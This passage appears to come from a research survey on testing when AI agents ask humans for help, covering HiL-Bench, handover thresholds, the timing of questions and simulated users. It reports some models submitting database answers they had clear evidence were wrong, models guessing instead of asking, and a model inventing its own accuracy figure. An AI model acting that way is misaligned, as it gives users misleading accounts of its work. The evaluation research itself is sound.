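Another control replaces sensible requests with useless ones. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes a test of 22 models on images they could not interpret without the user's help, such as an object hidden behind a block. Some models seemed willing to ask. When the researchers replaced the valid requests with absurd ones, such as "Rewind the video" for a sketch, one of those models chose the absurd requests 49 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the valid ones.

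| Comparison | What it isolates | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No ask action, then the ask action | The benefit of asking | Success rises by less than the questions cost |
| The ask action, then full information | Poor asking or poor use of answers, as opposed to lack of skill | A large gap remains |
| The agent's own questions, then as many random ones | The choice of moment | Random questions help just as much |
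| Low price, then high price | The response to cost | The ask rate doesn't change, or the most valuable questions disappear first |
| Reliable responder, then unreliable one | Whether the agent allows for bad answers | It asks both equally often and always obeys |
| Familiar tasks, then unfamiliar ones | General judgement, as opposed to habits from training | Errors rise but questions don't |

An agent trained at one price usually can't observe the price, so changing it during the test changes the agent's score but not its behavior. To see how behavior varies with price, the designer has to retrain the agent at each price, give it the price as an input, or move a threshold outside the model. It is best to report results at each price, not only as an area under the curve. In the responder test, the agent also needs evidence of which responders are reliable, such as a record of their past answers.

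Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *READY or Not* that an agent's success rate without help is a poor guide to how much help it needs. For each agent, they find the cheapest rule for sending cases to a human that reaches a target reliability, then test that fixed rule on new cases. They use new cases because a threshold chosen from many candidates looks better than it is on the cases used to choose it. In an audit of patient records, GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 per cent. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent under the study's model of human review, GPT-5.4 needed a human to check 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent.

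### HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is the most developed test of this kind for language models, with 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task, which the paper calls blockers. Some blockers are missing values, such as a query for "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Others are ambiguous requests, such as "countries in the Middle East", or contradictory instructions. The agent can't guess the answers or look them up. Reference models had to fail at least 95 per cent of the time without the ask action, and at least one model had to succeed on about 90 per cent of tasks when given full information.

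Agents discover most blockers only while working. The share of blockers Claude Opus 4.6 asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent when it could read a database task and ask questions but could not inspect the database. An agent therefore can't do well by asking everything at the start.

The agent asks through a tool called ask_human, which uses a fixed language model to compare the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Vague questions get no information, as with the strict simulators used against reward hacking, and a question about two blockers resolves at most one. In a check against human labels, the tool recognised 91 per cent of valid questions and wrongly rejected the rest. The information it returns is always correct, so the benchmark can't test how an agent copes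 with a mistaken user.

The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 8 per cent. The ordinary average of the two is 44 per cent, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5 per cent, so an agent that floods the user with questions scores poorly.

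Ask-F1 sets its own threshold for asking. If every relevant question resolves a new blocker, another question raises the expected score when its chance of being relevant is more than half the current Ask-F1. The agent with 50 questions gains from any question with more than a 7 per cent chance of being relevant, while an agent that scores 60 per cent needs more than a 30 per cent chance. The threshold rises with the agent's score, regardless of how much a question burdens the user.

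The table shows the original results. A task counts as passed if the agent solves it at least once in three attempts.

| Model and domain | Passed, full information | Passed, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
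| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with a best pass rate of 38 per cent on databases and 12 per cent on software.) Pass rates are low partly because the agent has to resolve every blocker. An agent with an independent 61 per cent chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 14 per cent of attempts.

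The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so the ask action hardly changed their behaviour. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes noticed a problem but did nothing about it. In 8 of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong but submitted it anyway.

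Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones do far better. On the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. The scores are unlabelled, but most correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so they are probably pass rates. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24 across both domains in the paper, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Within the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. If the new models solve 85 to 90 per cent of the tasks with full information, most of the gap has closed. But pass rates don't measure how many questions a model asks, so they can't show whether these models ask selectively or just ask more.

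The software and instructions around a model also affect the results. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. Adding a custom ask tool and firm instructions to use it raised the pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 7 to 53 per cent. The same kind of tuning raised the pass rate of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 only from 3 to 15 per cent. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. Designers should therefore test the complete system people will use, including its instructions.

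Every HiL-Bench task requires questions, so the benchmark has no cases in which silence is best. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) includes such cases. It removes information from long tasks and runs agents on them. If the agents still succeed, it labels the gap benign, and a question about it wastes the user's time. A test set for the office assistant should include folders with benign gaps, as well as folders where a wrong guess does harm.

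### Training on relevance

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* also turns its measure into a training reward. The agent gets +0.3 for a question that targets an unresolved blocker and −0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one. At the end it gets the share of blockers it found, between 0 and 1. If a question has probability p of being relevant, its immediate expected reward is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1,

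which is positive when p is above 25 per cent. The coverage bonus lowers that threshold. With four blockers, finding one more adds 0.25 at the end, so a question pays once p exceeds 0.1/0.65, or about 15 per cent.

According to the paper, a further condition prevents policies that never ask by setting the coverage bonus to zero when the agent finds no blockers. But the bonus would be zero in that case anyway. The agent has a reason to ask because relevant questions earn a positive reward.

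The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks in one domain, either databases or software, and tested it on 30 new tasks in each domain. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose, even though the model wasn't rewarded for solving the task. Training on databases also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, but by less. This suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. However, with 30 test tasks, a single task moves the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points, and both domains used the same responder and the same kinds of blocker. The result also doesn't show that the model would know when to ask about a person's preferences.

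This reward depends on whether a question is relevant, but not on the stakes or the user's time. Asking what to name a log file earns the same reward as asking which customer records to delete. The agent receives no penalty for a relevant question, even if the user needs an hour to answer it. Ignoring the stakes does little harm in the benchmark, because every blocker is essential to its task, but an office assistant trained this way would pester its user about trivial gaps. The designer could replace the 0.3 with the estimated value of the answer and subtract a penalty for the user's time on every question, relevant or not.

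### Inferring the threshold an agent uses

Ask-F1 doesn't measure how sure an agent has to be before it acts alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measure this from the agent's behaviour. They gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how often a simple rule gets such cases right. For example, they might tell a model that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a human.

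By varying the stated accuracy, the researchers could plot how often each model handed over at each level. They fitted a straight line and took the accuracy at which the handover rate crosses 50 per cent as the model's implicit threshold. The break-even formula, 1 − c/L, then gives the ratio of error cost to handover cost for which that threshold would be right:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in handovers |
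|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

Nobody told the models how bad an error was, so these results show their default behavior. GPT-5-mini acted as though an error were about twice as bad as a handover, and the smaller GPT-5-nano acted as though it were eleven times as bad. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Several curves went up and down instead of falling steadily, so a single number is only a rough summary.

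The same curve can be used to estimate how accurate a model thinks it is. The researchers removed the accuracy statement, measured the new handover rate, and used the curve to find the stated accuracy that would have produced that rate. These self-estimates averaged between 76 and 97 per cent, while true accuracy averaged between 75 and 80. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80 per cent was close to its true average of 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on spotting toxic comments. Designers should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of task.

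They then tried to move two of the models to the right threshold for an error that costs four times as much as a handover. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the best policy:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised this to nearly 100 per cent, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training, and at six different costs. But the examples taught the model to do the arithmetic with an accuracy stated in the prompt, not to judge its own reliability. When the prompt did not state the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and at the fourfold cost it was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

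The method also works for an agent that is unsure what its user wants. The designer can show the assistant the same folder many times, each time with a different stated chance that the user would be happy to lose it. With the earlier rewards (+1 for a harmless deletion, −5 for a harmful one) and a penalty of 0.6 for asking, the assistant should switch from asking to deleting when that chance reaches 88 per cent. If it switches at 70 per cent, it is deleting too readily.

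### Whether the question comes in time

Lin and colleagues also call for earliness, meaning that the signal to ask comes while the agent can still avoid or undo the mistake. Two runs can be equally likely to fail, one because the agent lacks information that a quick question would provide and the other because it has already deleted a folder. A measure of risk alone doesn't distinguish between them.

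*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. The researchers removed the ask action and supplied the missing information at set points in the run. The table shows the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts, for tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) and coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro). "Goal" means the desired result was unclear, and "input" means the data source was unclear.

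| | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Coding, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Coding, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10 per cent of the run. The paper presents this as its headline finding, but in coding even very late information about the goal raised success by 25 points, possibly because code is easy to rewrite. Some coding tasks were also so short that all five points in the run fell on the same action. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller rises and falls mean little.

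The models often asked late or not at all when left to decide for themselves on a set of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, but the same measurement works on any agent.

Position in the run is a crude measure of how early a question comes, though. In HiL-Bench a blocker may first appear halfway through, and the agent can't ask about it sooner. A more informative log records when the blocker became visible, when the agent asked, and when it first took a step that depended on the answer. For the office assistant, the most important figure is the share of necessary questions the agent asked before an irreversible deletion.

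### Simulated and human responders

Nearly all of these tests use a language model or a script as the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

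The simulators made the agent's job easier because they tended to give complete details at once, where a person might only write that they need help with a return. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of those from GPT-4o. An agent tested on simulators has less need to ask and gets fuller answers when it does. The automatic scoring was also unreliable. People judged that 71 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

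An agent can do either better or worse with people than with simulated users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with people. Part of this would happen even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on later runs. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded with 51 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent of speakers of African American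 Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted results for the second group less accurately.

Using several simulators helps, but they may share the same flaws. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the simulated user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tried four simulators on 60 tasks, and user participation improved results with all of them, although the conversations differed. The benefit is therefore less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but all four simulators could be too cooperative in the same way. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significant differences between simulated and human users under almost identical conditions.

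Better instructions don't reliably make a simulator behave more like real users. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated users on real conversations between developers and coding agents, which should make them more varied. But when Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to match their findings about people, some of its habits became more human while its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

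They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order. Participants in both human studies followed written goals, so the studies could not show whether an agent that is unsure what people want can discover a preference nobody has written down. To test that, people would have to bring their own folders and judge the results by their own wishes. With 100 independent decisions, a success rate near 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points. A sample of that size can detect a gap like the 14 points between people and the most lenient simulator, but not a much smaller one.
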